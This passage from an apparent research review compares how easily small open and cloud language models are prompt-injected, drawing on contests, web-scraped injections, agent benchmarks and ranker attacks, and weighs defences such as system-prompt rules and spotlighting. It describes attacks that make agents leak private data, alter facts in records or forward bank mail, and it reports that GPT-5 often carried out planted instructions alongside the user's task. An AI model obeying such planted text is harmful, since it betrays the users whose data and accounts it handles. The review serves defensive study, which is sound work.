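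Capability explained little of the variation in attack success across the 13 models. Attack success had a correlation of $r = -0.31$ with scores on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, so those scores account for about a tenth of the variation. A correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time ($p = 0.3$). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

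Training against injection didn't guarantee a good result either. Meta's SecAlign-70B was among the open models that were generally less robust than Claude and GPT, which fits Meta-SecAlign's poor results against other adaptive attackers.

Participants in the contest chose which models and scenarios to attack, so it wasn't a controlled experiment, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. However, the organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, so uneven effort probably doesn't explain the largest differences.

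### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a large open model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

An attacker who can beat the strongest model can probably beat most others with the same text. Such an attack is hard to find. Participants in the contest made about 12,000 attempts on Opus. Practising on a weak model is easier, but the resulting attacks work mostly on other weak models. If small open models resemble the weaker models in the contest, an attacker who downloads one and practises in private threatens mainly other small models. The contest included no small open models, so its results can't confirm this.

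The reruns also suggest that a developer can improve a product line quickly. The same attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the newer model, because 344 of the attacks came from contest entries that had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again, removing them would leave the older model's rate at about 37%. A comparison between a small model and last year's cloud models can therefore be out of date even if it was accurate at the time.

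### Models that only read documents

Many small models summarise or extract information without calling any tools. Two studies compared them with cloud models on this kind of work. Both found the small models easier to inject, though one measured injection rates of a few percent and the other more than 80%.

The low rates come from injections that people had already placed on real websites. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Some are instructions for an AI system to return random numbers, apparently to spoil the data that scrapers collect. Others are instructions to give a job candidate a perfect score. About 99% include an explicit instruction to disregard the model's earlier instructions, and most are in parts of a page that people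 don't see.

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 pages, each with a different injection, and asked 13 models to summarise them. They supplied each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read every response to see whether the model had followed the injection or pointed it out. The errors in the table are runs that produced no usable output.

| Group | Number of models | Followed the injection | Recognised the injection | Errors |
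|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8B | 3 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium, 8B to 70B | 5 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, 70B or more | 3 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed, size unknown | 2 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The small models followed injections about seven times as often as the closed ones. However, the large models followed twice as many injections as the medium ones, so resistance didn't rise steadily with size. The groups are also tiny. The small group consists of Qwen3.5 0.8B, LFM2 2.6B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the medium group includes Qwen3.5 9B, which also runs on a laptop.

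The page format affected the results as much as the choice of model. Pages supplied as HTML or as the server's raw response often exceeded the context window, especially for small models, and a model that fails to answer can't follow an injection. Plain text almost never caused errors, so it gives the fairest comparison. With plain text, the small models followed 8.0% of the injections, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

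Plain text was also the most dangerous format overall. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that identifies a line as a comment or as invisible to readers, so the injection looks like ordinary content. An email assistant that strips the formatting from the invoice before passing it to the model would create the same problem.

Small models rarely pointed out injections, but they usually didn't follow them either. In about three-quarters of the runs, they answered without mentioning or following the injection. Recognition didn't guarantee safety, since in six cases a model identified the malicious instruction and then complied. The closed models recognised injections more often, which fits the evidence that size helps a model notice unusual input, but they still pointed out only a quarter of the injections, although most were blunt.

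Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, found much higher rates with injections they wrote themselves. They asked five models to turn industrial documents, such as chemical safety sheets and suppliers' offers, into structured records. The injections told the model to override its task, leave out information, change a fact, break the required format or leak data. Over 3,000 trials, the success rates were:

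- 89.7% for Qwen2.5 7B
- 85.5% for Llama 3.1 8B
- 83.8% for Mistral 7B
- 55.8% for GPT-4o
- 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another

This result most clearly supports the view that small models are easier to inject. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 all came out in 2024, so GPT-4o's advantage over the other two isn't due to newer training methods. But the 45-point gap between Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and any of the small models, so the differences between the two cloud models matter at least as much here as those between GPT-4o and a 7B model.

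Watson and colleagues may have inflated their injection rates by adding the malicious instruction to the end of the prompt in half of the trials, instead of hiding it in the document. Developers train models to follow instructions in that position, so obeying one isn't clearly a failure. Attacks at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those inside documents. Watson and colleagues also didn't check whether the models did the work correctly without an attack.

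Instructing the model to change a fact was the most effective attack. It worked every time against GPT-4o and 45% of the time against Claude Sonnet, which resisted nearly everything else. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction. In an invoice, it might be a note that the supplier's account number has changed. A model of any size would struggle to reject that without checking another source.

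### Models that act as agents

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested small open models and cloud models as agents under the same protocol. Each model worked on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up software, by typing one command at a time inside an isolated container. The injections appeared in places the agent might read while working, including files, settings and terminal output. The 56 attacks were meant to make the agent take actions such as uploading a private key or giving every user access to the project's files.

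Nguyen and colleagues measured the injections' success in two ways. GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. A program also checked for concrete evidence, such as a changed password file or a connection to the attacker's server. For runs without added defences, the table gives both rates and the share of the user's tasks that GPT-4o-mini judged complete.

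| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, program | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4% | 6.9% | 65.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7% | 11.8% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9% | 14.6% | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
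| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.5% | 9.8% | not measured | 24.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
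| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | 18.5% | 60.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6% | 15.3% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 20.2% | 16.0% | 32.5% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |

According to the judge, the average attack success rate was 20.3% for the four small models and 19.2% for the 12 cloud models. By the program's measure, the cloud models did worse, at 16.8% compared with 12.2% for the small models. Cloud models had both the lowest and the highest rates, so knowing only that a model is small helps very little in predicting how it will do on this test.

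Small models may look better by the program's measure because they fail to complete the attacker's task. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of the user's tasks even without an attack. The judge found it compromised in 29.9% of runs, but the program found evidence of this in only 16.2%. Nguyen and colleagues inspected a sample of such disagreements and found that the agent had usually started to follow the injection but had not produced the result the attacker wanted.

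Llama 3.1 8B completed 45.0% of the INFUSE tasks without an attack, but *CounterSteer* (2026) reports that it completed only 13 to 15 of 56 AgentDojo tasks, too few to distinguish one defence from another.

GPT-5 completed 94.3% of the user's tasks while under attack, but the judge found it compromised in 26.3% of runs. It often treated the planted instructions as a necessary part of the task and carried them out along with the requested work.

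Low ability can't fully explain Qwen3-4B's low attack success rate. When not under attack, it completed 65.0% of tasks, the same share as GPT-5-Nano, and its attack success rate was only two percentage points higher than GPT-5-Nano's. This is the best evidence in the study that a small open model can be about as resistant as a cheap cloud model. But Qwen3-4B had fewer than half as many attack runs as most of the other open models, and it completed a smaller share of tasks under attack than GPT-5-Nano.

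Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate in the table, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. A spending limit cut many of its runs short, perhaps before the agent had reached or acted on an injection. The judge also missed 24 of the 60 runs that people had marked as compromised in a sample weighted towards difficult cases.

In the study's tests on 400 combinations of attack and task, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 29.6% against Llama 3.3 70B. With Meta-SecAlign's training, the rates fell to 11.5% and 7.8%. The larger model gained more from the training, but the trained 8B model was compromised less than half as often as the untrained 70B one. A developer choosing between these two would get more security from training the small model than from buying hardware for the large one, at least against fixed attacks.

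### Why the rates do not form one ranking

An attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model. Only a comparison within one test isolates the effect of the model, because different tests use different attacks, tasks and scoring rules, and usually a different program to connect the model to its tools.

These differences can affect injection rates more than the choice of model does. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses injections that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it, and *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) replaces the data in a simple task with an attack. The table shows how much results for the same model vary.

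| Model | Source | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues | All attempts in the contest | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues | Reruns of attacks that had beaten some model | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues | Scenarios in which at least one attack worked | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues | All attempts in the contest | 1.0% |
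| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Beyond Instruction Override* | Attacks that tamper with the task | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues | All attempts in the contest | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Nguyen and colleagues | Attacks on a command-line agent | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nguyen and colleagues | Attacks on a command-line agent | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Readable Before Actionable* | Attacks that replace the data | 27.1% |
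| Llama 3.1 8B | Watson and colleagues | Attacks on industrial records | 85.5% |

The three rates for Opus all come from the same contest. The 0.5% rate covers all attempts, including failed ones, while the 35.1% rate is the share of scenarios in which persistent attackers eventually succeeded (13 of 37). The lower rate might matter more to a company worried about occasional attacks in ordinary email, but the higher one is more relevant to a company that expects someone to target it specifically.

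Comparing injection rates from different tests can easily produce a false ranking. Qwen3-4B had a rate of 10.4% in INFUSE, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 11.1% in *Beyond Instruction Override*. Those figures make the 4-billion-parameter model look slightly safer than Sonnet, but no test in this report compared the two.

Some tests also count results that would have happened without an attack as successful attacks. A planted instruction to praise a paper appears to work if the model would have praised the paper anyway. *LongPIBench* (2026) therefore measures how often a model satisfies the attacker's goal when there is no injection. This happened 3% of the time in one set of results for a paper-reviewing task. A correction of that size hardly matters when attacks succeed almost every time, but it would be much larger than the differences between the Claude models in the contest.

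The scores in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, have the same limitation. For Claude Opus 4.5's card, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns how to break a model. A score against that kind of attacker can't be compared directly with a small model's score on a fixed list of injections.

The order of models within a test is more informative than the percentages, especially when it recurs under different attacks. Recent Claude models had some of the lowest rates in the contest, in INFUSE and in the test by Watson and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower rate than Qwen2.5 7B in that test and in *Readable Before Actionable* (27.1% versus 47.0%).

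Even which model is easier to attack can depend on the software around it. Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked in INFUSE in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model and task the same. Only 102 of the 456 attacks worked again. In Claude Code, 28.0% of the attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still worked, compared with 18.9% of those on GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini had been far easier to attack in the original setup. The Haiku figure is based on only 25 attacks, so the difference may be chance. A developer choosing between a small model and a cloud model would still learn more from attacking both inside the finished app than from any published rate.

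## Why a larger model can be easier to inject

In some tests, larger models are easier to inject than smaller ones, which is the opposite of what the capacity explanation predicts. In the agent tests by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, attacks succeeded more often against Qwen2.5 32B than against the 14B version. One reason may be that most attacks require the model to complete a task. A model that often fails to forward an email for its owner will also often fail to forward one for an attacker.

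### The steps of a successful injection

For an injection to succeed, the model has to take in the planted instruction, obey it and complete the action. If $T$, $O$ and $C$ stand for these three events, the probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(T)\times P(O \mid T)\times P(C \mid T, O)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so $P(O \mid T)$ is the probability that the model obeys an instruction it has taken in. A model can fail to take in an instruction if the text is too long or too heavily disguised. For example, the small models tested by Khodayari and colleagues produced no usable output on long web pages. Training against injection aims to make the model less likely to obey. Completing the instruction depends on ordinary skill, such as writing a valid tool call with the right address.

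Suppose a small model and a larger one both receive the invoice with the planted line. With invented numbers, the small model takes in the line 90% of the time, obeys 70% of the time when it does, and then manages to forward the bank's message 20% of the time. For the larger model, the figures are 95%, 40% and 80%:

$$0.9\times 0.7\times 0.2 = 12.6\% \qquad\qquad 0.95\times 0.4\times 0.8 = 30.4\%$$

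The larger model obeys the injected instruction much less often, but the attack succeeds against it more than twice as often. If the attacker only wanted the summary to include a certain word, both models could do it almost every time, and the attack would succeed about 63% of the time against the small model and about 38% against the larger one. An easier task can therefore make the small model the more vulnerable of the two.

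In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the program confirmed harm about half as often as the judge detected influence when the model was Llama 3.2 3B, and almost as often when it was GPT-5. Comparing these rates gives only a rough idea of how much completion varies between real agents, because for some models the program found more successful attacks than the judge did.

### Agents that call tools

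*AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. It suggested that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) provides much more evidence on small models. Xu, Liu and Nakayama propose a defence outside the model, but they also ran 15 open models without any defence, 13 of them with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. They tested each model on 929 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. The planted message told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's.

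The last column of the table shows the attack success rate divided by the share of users' tasks that the model completed when not under attack. If the attackers' tasks were as hard as the users', this ratio would estimate how often the model took in and obeyed the injection.

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.5% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 33.0% | 12.4% | 0.38 |
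| Qwen3 8B | 47.4% | 19.5% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.0% | 29.9% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 38.1% | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.5% | 8.1% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 81.4% | 38.4% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 90.7% | 20.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.8% | 12.3% | 0.13 |

In the Qwen3 family, attack success more than quadrupled between the smallest model and the largest, but the ratio rose only from 0.39 to 0.45, so greater ability could account for most of the increase in attack success. In the Gemma 4 family, E2B completed more than twice as many tasks as Qwen3 1.7B, yet only six of the 929 attacks on it worked. The ratio for Gemma 4 12B is more than 20 times as high as E2B's, which greater ability can't account for. The larger model must have been more likely to take in the injections or to obey them, unless the attackers' tasks were unusually hard for E2B.

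The ratio may also hide some of the effect of size. Many of the attackers' tasks could be easier than the users' tasks. If so, weak models would complete the attackers' tasks more often than their low scores suggest, and the ratio would overstate obedience most for those models. Obedience would then rise with size even in the Qwen3 family.

Larger models aren't always easier to attack. The 9B version of Qwen3.5 completed slightly more tasks than the 4B version, but attacks succeeded against it little more than half as often. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between tasks completed and attack success is about 0.6, so more capable agents were usually easier to attack, with large exceptions. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B and IBM's Granite 4.2 8B completed a similar share of tasks (72.2% and 75.3%), but attacks succeeded 12.4% of the time against LFM2.5 and 31.9% against Granite.

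Xu and colleagues ran each model once, with written reasoning turned off. Models that normally reason before acting might give different results.

### Attacks that take little skill

Larger models still do worse than smaller ones in several tests where the attacker's task is almost trivial. This suggests that smaller models' failure to complete the attacker's task is not the whole explanation.

An early example comes from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse. In its injection task, a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions inside them. The smallest models couldn't do this. Models trained with around $10^{21}$ operations could, but larger ones did worse as they began to follow the planted instructions. Most of today's small models are well past that point, since training a model with 1 billion parameters on a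 trillion tokens takes about $6\times10^{21}$ operations. The task measured how much probability a model gave to the wrong answer, so part of the decline could reflect growing confidence in answers that were already wrong.

*Readable Before Actionable* tested Llama 3.1 8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5 on 480 prompts built from 40 planted instructions. Its simple attacks include telling the model to reply with a particular word or number, which takes almost no skill to follow.

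| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (4-bit) | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The 3B and 7B Qwen models both completed every harmless task, so inability probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap between them. The gap between the 7B Qwen and the 8B Llama is twice as large, although these two models are almost the same size. The paper concludes that parameter count alone doesn't explain vulnerability and lists the training recipe and the chat format as plausible causes. The 14B model's lower rate is hard to interpret because the model ran in a 4-bit version and the 4.5-point difference could be due to chance.

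The paper also provides evidence that taking in an instruction is separate from obeying it. A simple classifier trained on the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B could usually tell whether a command in the input was a request to carry out or part of a text to process. It scored 0.92 for both models, where guessing scores 0.5, even when quotation marks did not reveal the answer. Both models therefore contained the information needed to reject a planted command, but Qwen obeyed far more often than Llama.

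The injected task is also easy in some attacks on search engines. Some search engines use a language model as a ranker, which compares passages and picks the one most relevant to a query. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in passages that the model had not picked, then checked whether it switched to them. The model only has to name a different passage for the attack to succeed. The researchers excluded invalid answers from the attack success rate, so a model couldn't appear secure by producing nonsense.

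One of the paper's attacks redefines what counts as relevant so that the model chooses the planted passage. The table shows how often the attack worked when the model had two passages to choose from and when it had four.

| Model | Two passages | Four passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.4% | 96.3% |
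| Gemma 3 1B | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 90.5% |
| Flan-T5 XL (3B) | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Attack success generally rises with size, but the smallest Qwen3 model is a large exception. In the two-passage test, the attack worked 75.3% of the time against the 0.6B model and 3.3% of the time against the 1.7B model, and the reason is unclear. A more direct attack, which told the model to choose the planted passage, worked at least 90% of the time against Qwen3 models of every size in the same test. Perhaps most of the small models could follow a direct order but could not apply a new definition of relevance. If so, the first attack failed because these models didn't properly understand it, even though the answer it called for was easy to give.

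Gemma 3 1B's low attack success rates probably don't reflect resistance. Even without an attack, it ranked passages much worse than an ordinary keyword search did. A model that always picked the first passage would never switch to the planted one, so its rate would be zero without it resisting the injection.

Flan-T5 XL, which has 3 billion parameters, ranked passages better than Gemma 3 4B when there was no attack, and the attacks barely affected its rankings. Yin and colleagues suggest that its architecture helps, because a separate component reads the whole input in both directions before the model writes anything. Flan-T5 is also an older model, and it failed to produce valid output when asked to put a whole list in order. It may resist injections partly because it follows fewer kinds of instruction, which would make it a poor basis for an agent.

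A stronger ranker also starts with better rankings, so an attack can lower their quality further. Yin and colleagues measured the quality of complete rankings with a standard score that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. On average, attacks cut this score by 52% for Qwen3 1.7B and by 74% for Qwen3 14B. They planted an instruction in every irrelevant passage, which few real attackers could do.

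### The attacker's goal

Size can help against one attack and hurt against another within the same family. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, planted instructions in the last tool result of 200 partly completed tasks. They used attacks with three kinds of goal:

- sending the user's private details, such as an email address or phone number, to the attacker with a messaging tool
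- abandoning the task to answer an unrelated question, such as how photosynthesis works
- changing the form of the answer, for instance by adding a quotation from a famous person

| Model | Send private details | Abandon the task | Change the answer's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.8% | 16.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 37.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.7% | 31.5% | 16.2% |
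| InternLM2.5 7B | 85.2% | 51.2% | 7.2% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 82.3% | 26.7% | 9.5% |

In all three families, the larger model was less likely to leak private details or abandon its task, which supports the view that small models obey injections more often. Sending the details takes one call to a tool that the planted text tells the agent to use. A 7B model can usually manage that, so its limited ability doesn't protect it as it can when an attack is harder to carry out.

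The larger models were more likely to change the form of their answers when a planted instruction called for it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to their better instruction-following, because a request for a quotation resembles one an ordinary user might make. Larger models may also be better at completing the planted task, since a model has to retain the requirement until it writes its final answer. One of the planted instructions was to write a numbered list of steps, which a model might do without being told. If larger models write such lists unprompted more often, the test overstates how often they followed the planted instruction.

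In the invoice example, the instruction to forward the bank's message resembles the leak tests, where the larger models did better. But the planted texts in those tests were in capital letters and openly asked for the user's information. A polite line about copying the accountant on bank correspondence would look more like an ordinary request, and it's uncertain whether a larger model would resist it any better.

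### Separating obedience from ability

The most direct way to separate the two is to give the agent each of the attacker's goals as an ordinary request from the user. The attack success rate then counts only the goals that the agent was able to complete:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{able}} = \frac{N(\text{completed on request and under injection})}{N(\text{completed on request})}$$

Suppose an agent can complete 20 of 100 goals when the user asks, and injections make it complete 12 of those 20. Its overall attack success rate is 12%, but its rate on the 20 goals it can complete is 60%. Xu and colleagues measured ability only on the users' own tasks, so the second rate can't be calculated from their results, which allow only a rough ratio.

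Other studies use partial substitutes. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) calculates attack success only among runs where the agent completed the user's task, and still finds a substantial rate. This excludes runs where the agent broke down, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have done what the attacker wanted. It also excludes runs where the agent dropped the user's task to serve the attacker.

Counting attempts avoids mistaking an agent's inability to complete an attack for resistance to it. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reports both how often an agent tries to carry out the injection and how often it succeeds. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts an attack on a web-browsing agent as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task, even if the agent never reaches the attacker's goal. Under the second measure,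 a weak agent that strays from the task because the planted text confused it could still appear to have obeyed the injection.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) instead varies how much work the injection requires. The attacker's goal can be on the current page, one step away, or several steps away. If attacks work on the current page but fail when they take several steps, the longer attacks probably failed because they required more work, not because the agent resisted the instruction.

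These measures separate obedience from ability, but they can't show whether a difference in obedience comes from size or training. Models in the same family can differ in training as well as size, because a developer may train the small ones on the outputs of the large ones or give the largest more rounds of training. A fair comparison would apply one training recipe to several sizes and then measure obedience on tasks that every size can complete. In the SecAlign tests, which meet the first condition, models with 4 and 27 billion parameters learned to resist fixed attacks about equally well. No comparable result exists for agents matched by ability.

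### As small models improve

Defenders of the capacity explanation can fairly reply to the results from agents that if a small model is hard to inject only because it can't do what the attacker wants, it will lose that protection as it improves. In the invented example, raising the small model's completion rate from 20% to 80% without changing anything else would raise the attack success rate from 12.6% to 50.4%, well above the larger model's 30.4%.

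Three successive Qwen models show a similar pattern in the tests by Xu and colleagues. The original Qwen3 4B completed 33.0% of tasks, a later version completed 61.9%, and Qwen3.5 4B completed 90.7%. The success rate of attacks also rose, from 12.4% to 16.8% and then to 20.6%. Size can't explain the increase, because all three models have 4 billion parameters.

But while the share of tasks completed almost tripled between the first model and the last, the attack success rate rose by only about two-thirds. The newest model therefore probably obeyed a smaller share of the injections it could carry out. Incompetence does hide some of the danger, but a small model can become less obedient to attackers as it becomes more capable.

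Training can raise ability and lower attack success at the same time. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 24.9% to 31.8% on the easiest AgentDojo tasks, and lowered attack success from 4.2% to 0.9%. A further round of DPO reduced attack success to zero, but task completion fell to 28.2%. The gains in ability are small enough to be partly chance, and the model still fails most of these tasks, so some of its protection comes from incompetence.

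A developer who replaces a small model with a more capable one of the same size can't assume that the old injection results still apply. The new model may be much better at summarising the owner's mail, but it may also be able to follow an injected instruction to forward the bank's message, which the old model couldn't do.

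## System prompts, delimiters and input filters around a small model

An app developer who chooses a small model usually has to accept its training as it is. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) points out that the universities and small companies that run models with 1 to 7 billion parameters often can't afford to retrain or keep red-teaming them. But these developers do control the text that goes into the model. Changing a system prompt takes minutes and needs no GPU, and anyone can read the prompt to see which rules apply.

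Some input defences aim to make the model ignore a planted instruction. Others remove or block the instruction before the model can act on it. These don't depend on the model to resist the instruction, but they do need a program that can recognise the attack.

### Safety rules in the system prompt

For the email assistant, the simplest defence is to add a few sentences to the system prompt telling the model to treat emails as material to summarise and never to carry out instructions inside them. No code enforces these rules, so they work only if training has taught the model to follow instructions reliably and to give the developer's rules more weight than the attacker's instructions. Wallace and colleagues found that explaining the instruction hierarchy in a system message helped much less than training on it. A small model that ranks instructions badly would gain little from the added sentences.

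A 2021 result suggests that small models also handle such prompts worse. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues gave models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing Python, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores, apparently by confusing them, and raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It also reduced toxic replies to toxic prompts more in the larger models. However, on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes lost about the same small amount of accuracy.

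This is weak evidence about today's small models. Askell and colleagues used models without instruction training, and only one had between 1 and 12 billion parameters (2.7 billion). Their prompt also contained no refusals and no list of rules, so it differs from what an app developer would write.

Askell and colleagues found a way to keep most of the prompt's effect without the prompt itself. In context distillation, a model learns to behave without the prompt $C$ as the original model behaved with it:

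$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $X$ is ordinary text. On a phone, context distillation would save memory. At Gemma 3 4B's rate of about 0.1 gigabytes per 1,000 tokens of context, a prompt of 4,600 words, or roughly 6,000 tokens, would occupy about 0.6 gigabytes. But context distillation requires training the model, and the developer chose a prompt to avoid training.

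Newer tests give conflicting results on how size affects obedience to system prompts. In the Qwen 3.5 family, larger models were better at ranking instructions with many levels of authority. Jaiswal and colleagues found something closer to the opposite when they tried 74 long adversarial prompts on each of six small models. Their system prompts contained safety policies and refusal templates, and stated that users could not override them. Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B almost never complied with the attacks, while Llama 3.2 3B complied about 39% of the time. Jaiswal and colleagues suspect that the Llama model's stronger instruction-following also made it follow the attackers' instructions.

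It is unclear how much the system prompt contributed to this difference, because Jaiswal and colleagues never ran the same 74 prompts without any defence. The models that did well with the safety rules also did well in a separate test of 73 jailbreaks with no defence. In that test, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B gave a harmful answer once, Qwen3 1.7B 8 times and Llama 3.2 3B 36 times.

Larger models seem to do better in another of their tests without defences, which used 94 simpler prompts. The paper calls these prompts injections, although many are closer to jailbreaks because a user types them to get past safety rules. Between 31% and 71% of the prompts worked on each of the four models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and none worked on the six models with 3 to 7 billion.

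Some of the zeros behind this apparently sharp effect of size are doubtful. Phi-3 and Mistral 7B often returned nothing, which Jaiswal and colleagues counted as a refusal. They attribute the empty outputs to a safety mechanism that stops the model before it starts writing. A fault in the test software could produce the same result, and Qwen3 4B completed none of the 73 jailbreak prompts. Even if the cause is a safety mechanism, an assistant that returns nothing when asked to summarise the mail avoids harm only by failing to do its task.

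### Repeating the request and marking untrusted text

Some injections exploit the order of the input. In a completion attack, the attacker writes a fake answer to the user's request, so that the original job looks finished, and then adds a new instruction. The developer can counter this by repeating the user's request after the emails, which makes it the last instruction again. Repetition adds only a few tokens, but an attacker can anticipate it by telling the model to disregard whatever comes next. Repetition can also conflict with a model's training. The original SecAlign data trained Llama 3.3 70B to ignore the last instruction in its input, which here would be the user's.

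A related technique adds a reminder about safe behaviour to each request. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, tested a 44-token reminder on Llama 2 7B against nine kinds of jailbreak. Eight of them each succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. The ninth, CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task, succeeded 25.5% of the time. Without defences, the nine attacks succeeded against the same model 43.8% of the time on average, though on a different set of harmful requests. A reminder can apparently help a 7-billion-parameter model considerably when the model can detect that a request is harmful, but the instruction to forward an email doesn't look harmful.

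Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, instead marks untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. The simplest version puts delimiters before and after the email. Another inserts a special character between all the words, so that a planted line in the middle of the invoice is marked too. A third encodes the whole email, for example in Base64, with an instruction to decode it before summarising. Encoding makes the planted line look least like an instruction, but the model has to be able to read it. A model like TinyLlama, which could not decode ArtPrompt, would probably fail on a Base64 invoice too. Many small models may therefore be unable to use encoding.

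OpenClaw wraps text from outside sources in delimiters that label it as external and untrusted, and adds a longer security notice to some kinds of content. It does the same with text extracted from attachments. The label gives the model information it would otherwise lack, but the model still has to act on it.

### Forged role markers

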